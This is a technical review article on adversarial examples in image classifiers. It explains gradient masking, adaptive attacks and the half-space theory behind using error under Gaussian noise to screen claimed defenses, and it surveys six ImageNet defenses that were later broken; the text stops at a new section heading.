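# Error under random noise as a sanity check on claimed adversarial defenses

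## Adversarial examples, and why claims of defense are hard to verify

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker takes a photograph that the classifier had labeled correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then labels it differently. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since about 2013 and have published hundreds of defenses against it. Most of the defenses that other people examined closely did not work.

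Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (January 2019), suggested a quick way to screen such defenses by adding large random noise to the test images and checking whether the defended classifier makes far fewer mistakes than the undefended one. Researchers wanted this indirect test because their usual way of measuring robustness often goes wrong.

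### Images as points, errors as a region

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each image is a point in a space of n = 3,072 dimensions, and a small change to the image moves it a short distance in that space. The classifier assigns a label to every point in the space, though nearly all of them look like static.

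The error set E is the set of all points that the classifier labels wrongly. By the usual convention, an altered photograph keeps the label of the original, so if a little noise is added to a picture of a frog, its correct label is still "frog". The adversarial distance d is the distance from a clean image to the nearest point of E. If the classifier mislabels the clean image, d is zero.

Two measures of distance are most common in the literature. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. A change of 8/255 (about 0.03) to every value in a CIFAR-10 image is hard to see. Its ℓ∞ norm is about 0.03, and its ℓ2 norm is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives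 a smaller ℓ2 norm, 1, but an ℓ∞ norm more than thirty times larger.

A claim of robustness therefore needs a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. Common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The robustness of a classifier at budget ε is the share of test images whose adversarial distance is greater than ε.

### Measuring robustness by searching for errors

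That definition is exact, but nobody can compute it directly for networks of a useful size. Even if the attacker considers only the extreme moves within an ℓ∞ budget, raising or lowering each of the 3,072 values by the full ε, there are 2³⁰⁷² candidate images, a number with more than 900 digits. Ford and colleagues point out that computing robustness perfectly means solving an NP-hard problem for every image in the test set, and no efficient general method is known for such problems.

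So researchers run an attack instead, meaning a program that searches for an error within the budget. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the field's default. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less sure of the true label. It also needs the gradient of L with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Starting from a random point within the budget, the ℓ∞ version repeats one update:

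x_next = clip( x_now + α · sign(gradient of L at x_now) )

At each step, every pixel value moves by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The clip operation, which is the "projection" in the attack's name, then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. After some number of steps, the experimenter checks whether the classifier now gives the wrong label.

If an attack finds an error within the perturbation budget, the model is not robust on that image. A failed attack proves little, because the search may have missed an error. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore only an upper bound on robustness. Goodfellow (2018) makes this point in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* and adds that a security guarantee requires a lower bound.

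Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that they had trained to withstand attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. It kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, but stronger searches lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. Three years later, Croce and Hein (2020) tested the group's CIFAR-10 model with AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and measured 44.04%. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds. Measured accuracy levelled off in this case as the attacks improved, but other defenses fell much further. For 13 of the 49 non-randomized models that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack cut the published figure by more than 10 percentage points, and for eight of them by more than 30.

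Some methods prove a lower bound on robustness. In 2019, though, they worked mainly on networks built to make the proof possible, and they certified far less robustness than the best unproven defenses appeared to have.

Noise error is much easier to measure. It is the share of test images that a classifier mislabels after Gaussian noise of level σ is added, which means adding an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. To measure it, one adds the noise, runs the classifier and counts the errors. This involves no gradients and no search that could fail, and the uncertainty is ordinary sampling error, as in a poll. With 10,000 noisy images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) likewise notes that a few hundred or a few thousand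 random samples are enough to estimate an average, but that no amount of averaging gives a worst case.

Their illustration shows why measuring error under random noise cannot replace measuring adversarial robustness. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an adversary who knows where to look can trigger one every time. Connecting error under noise to adversarial distance requires an argument about the shape of the set of inputs the model gets wrong.

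### Gradient masking

A defense can make a gradient-based search for errors fail by making the gradient uninformative, without removing any of the errors. This is called gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016).

Goodfellow gives a one-line example that puts a staircase function h in front of an ordinary undefended classifier g. The function rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255, and the "defended" classifier computes g(h(x)). Because h is flat between steps, a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so it stays where it started. A researcher who ran only this attack would report that it did almost no harm.

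But the errors are still in the same places. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the values of an image in that format already lie on the steps, and h doesn't change them. Every such image that fooled g therefore fools the defended classifier too. An attacker can find one by running PGD on g alone, then give the result to the defended classifier.

Real cases are usually less obvious and often unintentional. The loss that PGD normally maximizes becomes flat when a classifier is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% under their improved PGD with the standard loss but 40.22% under the full set of attacks, so testing with the standard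 loss alone would have overestimated its robustness by nearly a factor of two.

Papernot and colleagues found the same effect by a different method. They trained a classifier on its own adversarial examples, made with a small budget, and then attacked it with a budget twice as large. Examples computed from the classifier's own gradient fooled it 10.12% of the time. Examples computed from a substitute, a separate network trained to imitate the classifier's answers, fooled it 38.54% of the time. An attacker with full access to the gradient should do better than one working from an imitation, so the classifier still had errors that its gradient didn't help the attacker find.

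### Adaptive attacks and adversarial training

The remedy for a misleading evaluation is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defense. Against the staircase, the attacker would notice it and compute the gradient as if it were absent. Carlini and colleagues base this requirement on Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. An attack that worked well on earlier defenses is not enough, because its settings were suited to those defenses.

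One successful attack is enough to break a defense, but to verify it, its designers would have to show that no attack can succeed. In practice, the most they can offer is a record of serious attempts that failed, and they make those attempts themselves, despite having the most reason to want them to fail. Adaptive evaluation does not fully solve this problem. Nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive evaluation by 2020, up from about a third in 2018, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they chose. They concluded that no single attack strategy would have been enough for all thirteen.

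Adversarial training is the main defense that has held up. The idea is simple: while the model is learning, keep generating adversarial examples against its current state, and train it to label those correctly. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues it is a problem with two nested parts,

minimize over weights θ: the average over training images of [ the maximum over changes δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

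where y is the true label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately at each training step. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever PGD returns. For the CIFAR-10 model above they used seven PGD steps per image. The gain had a price, since accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same network with normal training.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. If the inner attack is weak, the model can lower its training loss by degrading the attack's gradient, which is easier than moving its errors further away. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a large image classifier trained against one-step attacks. The classifier looked robust to those attacks because it had learned to degrade the gradient they depended on.

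### The situation in 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defenses accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's leading venues. Nine of the accepted defenses claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but came without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that necessarily follows from how a defense works. Using purpose-built attacks within the budgets set by the defenses' designers, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Four of the seven ended at 0% accuracy.

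The two defenses that survived were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy, and a variant of it that claimed much less. The variant kept about 15% accuracy at half the budget, compared with over 70% for the original method. Ford and colleagues surveyed the hundreds of defense papers published since 2014 and knew of only one, that of Mądry's group, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

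These papers had passed peer review at a top conference, and experts had to work hard to find the flaws. Only four of the nine defenses had complete source code available when Athalye and colleagues wrote. Carlini and colleagues later reported that the team had spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. A reviewer with many submissions could not do this for each one.

The shortage of confirmed defenses has since eased. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, the earliest from 2018, for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 alone from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every entry. But *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) still describes progress on small perturbations as slow, and attributes this partly to evaluations that lack rigor.

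At the start of 2019 there was no leaderboard of that kind and no AutoAttack. Error under random noise offered skeptical readers a measure that took no expertise to produce and that a useless gradient could not distort. In the conference version of Ford and colleagues' paper, published later that year with the first two names swapped, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) recommended noise error to designers of defenses as a "computationally tractable evaluation metric".

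## The proposed check and the reasoning behind it

Ford and colleagues ended their January 2019 paper by recommending that anyone who publishes a defense report, besides accuracy under attack, how well the defended classifier performs on images with ordinary damage such as random noise, blur or fog. They gave four reasons for this recommendation.

Testing on damaged images can expose weaknesses that attacks miss. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues withstands many small perturbations, but on images with severely altered contrast its accuracy was only 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinarily trained classifier. Counting errors on damaged images is also far easier than searching for the nearest error. None of the failed defenses that Ford and colleagues examined had reduced errors in Gaussian noise, so they advised readers to be "highly skeptical" of a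 defense that improves only accuracy under attack. They also argued that a classifier that still makes errors on damaged images is not secure.

The noise check is the simplest way to follow this advice. It compares the noise error of the defended and undefended classifiers on the same test images at the same noise level. A defense that has moved errors away from the clean images should sharply lower noise error. If noise error is unchanged, the nearby errors are probably still there, and the attack in the defense's own evaluation probably missed them. The strength of this inference depends on how noise error relates to adversarial distance.

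### The half-space formula

The relation is exact when the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat. Suppose that a clean image x₀ lies at Euclidean distance d from a flat boundary, and that the error set E is everything on the far side. This is the half-space model. Let u be the direction of the shortest route from x₀ to the boundary, written as a vector of length 1. Let z be the noise, a list of n independent normal numbers with standard deviation σ. Moving parallel to the boundary never changes the label, so only the part of the noise that points along u matters. The noisy image x₀ + z is an error exactly when

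u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + … + uₙzₙ > d

A weighted sum of independent normal numbers is itself normal. This one has mean zero and variance σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. So the noise pushes the image toward the boundary by a normal random amount with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noise error μ is the chance that this amount exceeds d:

μ = Φ(−d/σ), or equivalently d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

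Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For any μ below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so d is positive.

Ford and colleagues work through an example with σ = 0.1 and a noise error of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier that gets 99% of these noisy images right therefore still has an error more than 20 times closer to the original than the typical noisy image is. In three dimensions, noise of the same level would have a typical length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. The large gap between random and adversarial changes comes from the number of dimensions and does not require an unusual decision boundary.

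The noise error depends on d and σ only through their ratio, so doubling the adversarial distance has the same effect as halving the noise level. The formula gives these values for an undefended classifier with d = 0.23 and for a defense that doubles the distance:

| Noise level σ | Noise error, d = 0.23 | Noise error, d = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00016% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.00016% |
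| 0.2 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 28% |

At σ = 0.1, a real doubling of the distance d would reduce errors from one noisy image in 100 to about one in 600,000. At σ = 0.4, the error rate would fall from 28% to 12%, which is still easy to measure. A defense that only masks gradients doesn't change d, so its error rate under noise would stay at the values in the middle column.

These figures describe a single image. A test set's noise error is an average over images at different distances from the decision boundary, and the closest images contribute most of it. Suppose half the images have d = 0.1 and the other half d = 0.5. At σ = 0.2 their noise errors are 31% and 0.6%, so the average is about 16%. From that average, the formula gives a distance of 0.20, but the mean distance is 0.30 and no image lies at 0.20. For a test set, the formula therefore gives a rough idea of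 how large a drop to expect but cannot recover the distances. Real noise errors vary a great deal between images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that Ford and colleagues trained and tested on noise of level 0.1, about 40% of the test images had a noise error of at least one in 1,000.

### Earlier work on random and adversarial noise

Ford and colleagues credit earlier papers with this relation. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already shown that a classifier's robustness to random noise differs clearly from its robustness to adversarial changes. The main precursor is *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), which examined how far one must move in a random direction before the label changes. When the number of dimensions, n, is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest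 route to the decision boundary. Only about 1/√n of a random movement goes toward the boundary, so a random change has to be about √n times as long as the adversarial distance, or about 55 times as long for CIFAR-10 images.

They proved this for linear classifiers and then for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small. To measure curvature, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point while staying entirely on one side of it. This ball can be any size if the boundary is flat, and gets smaller as the boundary bends more sharply. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere along the boundary between two classes. The proof requires a flatter boundary in higher dimensions, because random noise travels further before crossing it.

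To cover the range between adversarial and random changes, they picked a random subspace with m of the n input dimensions and looked for the smallest change within it that altered the label. In theory, its length should be √(n/m) times the adversarial distance. On four networks, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the large photograph collection ImageNet, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one, even when the subspace had only a hundredth of the dimensions. This is good evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat. But they still searched for the worst change inside each subspace, so the experiment did not directly test purely random noise.

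Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, came closer to the noise check. They extended the theory to Gaussian noise for boundaries that fit between two parallel planes near the image. They tested it on 30,000 ImageNet images with the network VGG-19, adding noise only to nearly white pixels, and looked for the noise length at which 15% of noisy copies changed label. The theory predicts a length between ½√n and 2√n times the adversarial distance. Most results fell roughly in that range, though results for images with many white pixels could exceed it.

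These papers use the distance to the decision boundary to estimate how much random noise a classifier can tolerate. Ford and colleagues did the reverse and used error under random noise to judge claims about adversarial distance.

### Why the noise has to be large

It may seem natural to test with random changes of the same size as the attacker's. For a budget of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, Gaussian noise of typical length 0.5 has a level of 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. A boundary at distance 0.23 is then nearly 26 standard deviations away, and the chance that a noisy image crosses it is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The undefended classifier would make practically no additional errors, which leaves a defense nothing to improve. (Random search within the budget has a separate use as a test for broken attacks, but it cannot compare distances in this way.)

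Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a general version of this point. Take a flat boundary at distance d, and draw a random point from the ball of radius r around the image, where r is at least d. The chance that the point lies beyond the boundary is at most

½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

With d = 0.23, r = 0.5 and n = 3,072, this chance is less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰. For any fixed ratio of r to d, it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions, n, grows.

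Sutton and colleagues also tested random noise on real networks. For every image on which an attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times the length of the successful attack, and recorded whether any caused an error. For classifiers that separate two CIFAR-10 classes, the typical share of test images with at least one error was 0.17% at twice the attack's length, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. For ResNet50 and VGG19, two ImageNet classifiers with a thousand classes, it was 2.5% and 1.4% even at ten times. They conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples.

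That conclusion is right for noise on the scale they used, but the noise check uses much larger noise. Under the half-space model, a 1% noise error requires noise about 24 times as long as the adversarial distance on CIFAR-10, and about 170 times as long on 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet images. The check is also easier than detection because it only requires counting how often two classifiers fail, not finding the adversarial example near any particular image. Large noise makes both counts big enough to compare.

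Large noise has a drawback, however, because a boundary that looks flat near the image may bend further out. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measured how much this matters. They replaced a network with a linear approximation around each image, used it to compute the share of noisy copies that would keep their label, and compared the result with a direct count over 10,000 noisy copies. With two classes, their calculation reduces to the half-space formula. With more classes, it accounts for several flat boundaries without counting the same noisy image twice. On a CIFAR-10 network, the approximation was accurate for small σ and became less accurate as σ grew. For networks trained to respond more smoothly to input changes, it stayed accurate up to higher noise levels.

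Choosing σ therefore involves a trade-off. The half-space model describes small noise best, but small noise causes too few errors to measure. At very high noise levels the half-space model must fail, because a single flat boundary cannot produce a noise error above 50%, and real classifiers exceed that. In Ford and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ImageNet classifier mislabeled 59.7% of images on average over five severities of Gaussian noise. Comparing a defended classifier with an undefended one is still meaningful at such levels, but the result cannot be validly converted into a distance.

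### What is proved and what is only measured

Part of the link between noise error and adversarial examples holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its error set. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by the mathematician Christer Borell. Suppose that noise of level σ around an image lands in the error set E with probability μ. Then for any distance t,

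probability that a noisy image lies within t of E ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ )

The two sides are equal when E is a half-space. The inequality is related to the result that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with the same area. Here, the probability that a noisy image lands in E takes the place of area. Among all error sets with the same probability, a half-space puts the fewest noisy images close to an error.

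If μ is below one half, setting t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of the noisy images therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, the same expression as in the half-space formula. With a noise error of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error. Robustness around noisy images thus requires an extremely low noise error. Ford and colleagues calculate that at σ = 0.6 the noise error must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the median distance to an error can exceed 5.

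They compared five classifiers against this limit. For each test image they took 1,000 noisy copies, ran PGD from each copy to find the nearest error, and recorded the median distance. The medians were close to the limit for the measured noise errors. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had larger distances than the ordinary one mainly because it had a lower noise error. The theorem also gives a check on the attack, since a median clearly above the limit would prove that PGD had missed errors.

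Claims about defenses concern clean images, but the theorem does not cover any single clean image. The clean image is at the center of the cloud of noisy copies, 5.54 from a typical copy when σ = 0.1. Changing the classifier's labels in a small ball around the center would hardly change the noise error, and the inequality would still hold.

For clean images, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to estimate the distance from the clean image to its nearest error. If the boundary is flat, that distance should be 2.33 times the noise level. They plotted the two quantities for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, with each point showing the medians for 50 test images. Some of the classifiers had ordinary training, some were trained on noisy images, and one was trained adversarially. Most points lay close to the predicted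 line. The adversarially trained classifier was furthest from it, and its nearest errors were further away than its error rate under noise would suggest.

The fit is good, but the measurements have limits. PGD gives the distance to the nearest error it finds, so the true distances could be shorter. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, so the plot does not cover classifiers with more distant errors. Each point is a median, so individual images may behave differently.

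Ford and colleagues separately examined one such image, a photograph of a panda. An ImageNet classifier labeled 0.1% of its noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The half-space formula therefore predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the classifier labeled the image an indri, a kind of lemur. The estimate based on poodle errors alone was thus about ten times the distance to the nearest error found.

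One of Sutton and colleagues' results also fits a flat boundary badly. By their inequality, 2,000 random changes of up to ten times the adversarial distance should produce an error on at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but they found errors on about 40%. Either their attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error, or the boundaries curve toward the images. The first explanation is plausible because the attack searched along a single direction, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

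### Two classifiers that break the link

Simple constructions show that some such assumption about shape is unavoidable, because neither robustness nor low noise error implies the other.

A classifier could give the right label to every point within Euclidean distance 0.5 of a clean test image and a wrong label everywhere else, as long as images of different classes are more than 1 apart. It would be perfectly robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But noise of level 0.1 moves images about 5.5 away from the originals, with very little variation, so practically all the noisy images would be mislabeled and the noise error would be close to 100%. The noise check would raise a false alarm, rejecting the classifier even though its robustness claim is true.

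The opposite case is a classifier that labels everything correctly except in a tiny pocket near each clean image, say a ball of radius 0.01 whose center is 0.05 away. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool it on every image. But the chance that noise of level 0.1 lands in the pocket is below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, so no feasible number of noisy images would reveal it. The classifier would wrongly pass the check with a noise error of zero. Sutton and colleagues call such a classifier deterministically unstable but probabilistically stable, meaning that a damaging change exists but random noise almost never produces it.

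Both classifiers are artificial, and neither contradicts the isoperimetric inequality. In the first, almost all noisy images are already errors. In the second, the noise error is so small that the inequality allows the typical noisy image to be very far from any error. The two classifiers show that the noise check depends on an empirical claim about trained networks, that errors close to an image belong to large regions that noise can also hit.

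Ford and colleagues looked for such regions directly by drawing two-dimensional slices through image space. Each slice passed through a clean image, an error found with noise and an error found with PGD. In their main examples, the two errors belonged to one connected region with a fairly straight edge, and the PGD error stood out only because it was closer to the clean image. They also show slices that look different, including one in which the two errors have different wrong labels. Because the slices are flat and the image space has 3,072 dimensions, they can only suggest the shape of a region.

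### Running the check

The tester first needs a range of noise levels at which the undefended classifier makes clearly more errors than on clean images but still does much better than guessing. Under the half-space model, doubling d produces the largest absolute drop in error when σ is about 1.5 times the original distance. The undefended classifier then has a noise error of about 25% and the defended one about 9%. At lower noise levels, the ratio between the two error rates is larger, but there may be too few errors to compare. At σ = 0.1 in the example above, a defense that doubled the distance and one that tripled it would both probably make no errors on 10,000 noisy images. Since the distances vary between images and are unknown in advance, it is best to measure the whole curve of noise error against σ.

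The noise check needs only the average error over the test set, so one noisy copy of each image is usually enough when the set has 10,000 images. A fall in error from 28% to 12% is then nearly thirty times its standard error. Ford and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times at each noise level when they applied it to published defenses. Estimating the noise error of each individual image takes far more computation. Han and colleagues needed around 10,000 noisy copies per image before their counts settled, which took about 20 minutes for 50 images on a graphics processor. They note that work on classifiers that vote over noisy copies used 100,000 per image.

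The noise should be added directly to the numbers that the classifier receives, because saving the noisy images in a compressed format can change the result. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier trained on noise had 57% accuracy under the most severe Gaussian noise when they added it in memory, but only 10% on the publicly released JPEG files with the same type of noise. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Large noise also pushes many pixel values below 0 or above 1. Clipping them back into range weakens the noise, so the tester has to clip the same way for both classifiers.

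The check counts an error when the classifier's label for a noisy image differs from the true label of the clean image. Han and colleagues instead measure the share of noisy copies that keep the label the classifier gave to the clean image, which suits their purpose of finding vulnerable images. As a test of defenses, their measure would be easy to pass, because a classifier that labels every image "frog" is perfectly consistent even though its error under noise is 90% on ten equally common classes.

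The comparison should use absolute error on noisy images rather than the loss of accuracy from clean to noisy images. Suppose noise reduces an undefended classifier's accuracy from 95% to 50%, and a defended one's from 60% to 50%. The defended classifier loses only 10 points instead of 45, but both have the same error rate on noisy images. The defended classifier's drop is smaller only because it is less accurate on clean images. The undefended classifier should otherwise match the defended one as closely as possible, with the same architecture and training data, so that the defense is the only difference.

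Ford and colleagues set no threshold for how large the reduction must be. For a claim in the ℓ2 norm, the half-space formula gives a rough estimate. Most claims use the ℓ∞ norm and must first be converted. If the boundary is flat, the ℓ2 distance equals the ℓ∞ distance multiplied by |u₁| + … + |uₙ|, where u is again the direction of the shortest route in the ℓ2 norm. This sum ranges from 1, if only one pixel value matters, to √n, if all matter equally. For a random direction in CIFAR-10's space it is about 44, so an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4, and the noise error at σ = 0.4 would be about 0.03%. But if the classifier's decision depended on a single pixel value, the ℓ2 distance would be 0.03 and the noise error 47%. An ℓ∞ claim therefore implies a large fall in noise error only when the classifier's decision depends on many pixels.

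## The broken ImageNet defenses that the check would have flagged

Ford and colleagues tried the noise check on six kinds of ImageNet defense that other researchers had already broken. Each defense alters the image to try to disrupt whatever an attacker has added, then passes it to a fairly standard network for labeling.

### What the six defenses do

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested three of them. Bit-depth reduction rounds every color value to one of a few levels. Guo's group used 3 bits per value, which leaves 8 levels instead of the usual 256, so this is Goodfellow's staircase with much wider steps. JPEG compression saves the image in the familiar lossy format, here at quality 75 out of 100, and opens it again, which loses some fine detail. Total variance minimization is more elaborate. It discards a random half of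 the pixel values and then reconstructs the picture by solving

minimize over images z: [ mismatch between z and the remaining pixel values ] + λ · [ total difference between neighboring pixels of z ]

The second term favors smooth pictures, and λ, set to 0.03, controls how strongly. The reconstruction is meant to remove an attacker's small changes.

In one of Guo and colleagues' main tests, the attacker knew the network's weights but did not know that the defender would transform the image. A network trained on images reconstructed by total variance minimization labeled 31% to 48% of the attacked images correctly, depending on the attack, compared with 66% of clean ones. Guo and colleagues described bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression as weak in this setting. Athalye and colleagues later bypassed every transformation in the paper. They reduced accuracy to 0% against the strongest one,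 using changes whose ℓ2 norm was only 1% of the image's. In the original tests, the best transformations had appeared to keep accuracy above 60% against changes of that size, the smallest tested.

The fourth defense is pixel deflection, which Prakash, Moran and colleagues introduced in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018). It picks about 100 pixels, preferably outside the main object, and replaces each with a randomly chosen pixel nearby. A denoising step then smooths the result. The paper reports results for six attacks on images that the network had labeled correctly before the attack. Depending on the attack, the undefended network still labeled 4.8% to 26.3% of these images correctly, while the defended network, with a majority vote over ten runs, labeled 81.5% to 98.0% correctly. Three months later, Athalye and Carlini reduced the defended network's accuracy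 to 0% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018).

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues trained a neural network to clean the image. They first trained it to restore the original pixels, which raised accuracy at a budget of 4/255 only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The denoiser left a small residue that grew from layer to layer of the classifier until it changed the label. They then trained the denoiser to reproduce the classifier's internal response to the clean image instead, and accuracy rose to 75.2%, one point below accuracy on clean images. At 16/255 it was 69.2%. Athalye and Carlini also reduced this defense to 0% at 4/255.

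The last of the six defenses randomly resizes and pads each image instead of trying to clean it. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each image from 299 pixels on a side to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331 pixels, which gave 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The network Inception-v3 kept 52% to 98% accuracy against attackers who did not know about this step, and 33% to 81% against attackers who prepared for 21 of the combinations at once. Xie and colleagues called an attack on all the combinations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked them all by sampling, with a budget of about 8/255, and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

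Before that, the guided denoiser and the random resizing had taken first and second place among 107 defense teams in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They faced 156 attacks submitted by other participants. Xie's team had combined the resizing with an adversarially trained network.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye and colleagues sorted the defenses they broke by what goes wrong with the gradient.

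A shattered gradient does not exist or points in a useless direction, often because the defense contains a step such as rounding. Numerical instability can have the same effect. To get around this, the attacker runs the defense unchanged but computes the gradient using a smooth function that gives similar results. If the defense is meant to return nearly the same picture, the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged.

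Some arithmetic on bit-depth reduction shows why an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing gradients. With 8 levels, adjacent levels are 1/7 apart. Suppose the attacker raises every value by 8/255. If the values are spread evenly between levels, about 22% of them cross a rounding threshold, and each of those jumps by a full 1/7. The average change after rounding is 22% of 1/7, which is 8/255 again. Rounding concentrates the change in fewer values but doesn't make it smaller on average, so a gradient that ignores the rounding still points in a useful direction.

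A stochastic gradient differs from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices. An attack based on a single run adapts to that run's choices and may fail on the next. Averaging the gradient over many runs avoids this by giving the direction that works best across the range of choices. Xie's team had attacked 21 fixed combinations, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that this attack had adapted too closely to them.

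Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defense that runs a network many times in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient is a product of many factors, so it can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. An attacker can avoid this by searching over a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

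Bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and total variance minimization shatter the gradient. Total variance minimization is also random, so the attack on it needed both the substitute function and the averaging. By the same definitions, pixel deflection also shatters the gradient and is random. Random resizing and padding gives a stochastic gradient. Ford and colleagues wrote that the defenses they tested cause "vanishing gradients", but none of the six does under this classification. They also credited Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's paper with breaking all six, although Athalye and Carlini broke pixel deflection and the guided denoiser in a separate note.

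The guided denoiser is an ordinary neural network with no random choices, so its gradient is available and useful, and it fits none of the three categories. Athalye and Carlini ran standard PGD on the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0%, and for every image they could make the classifier give whatever wrong label they chose.

### Tests that left the defense out

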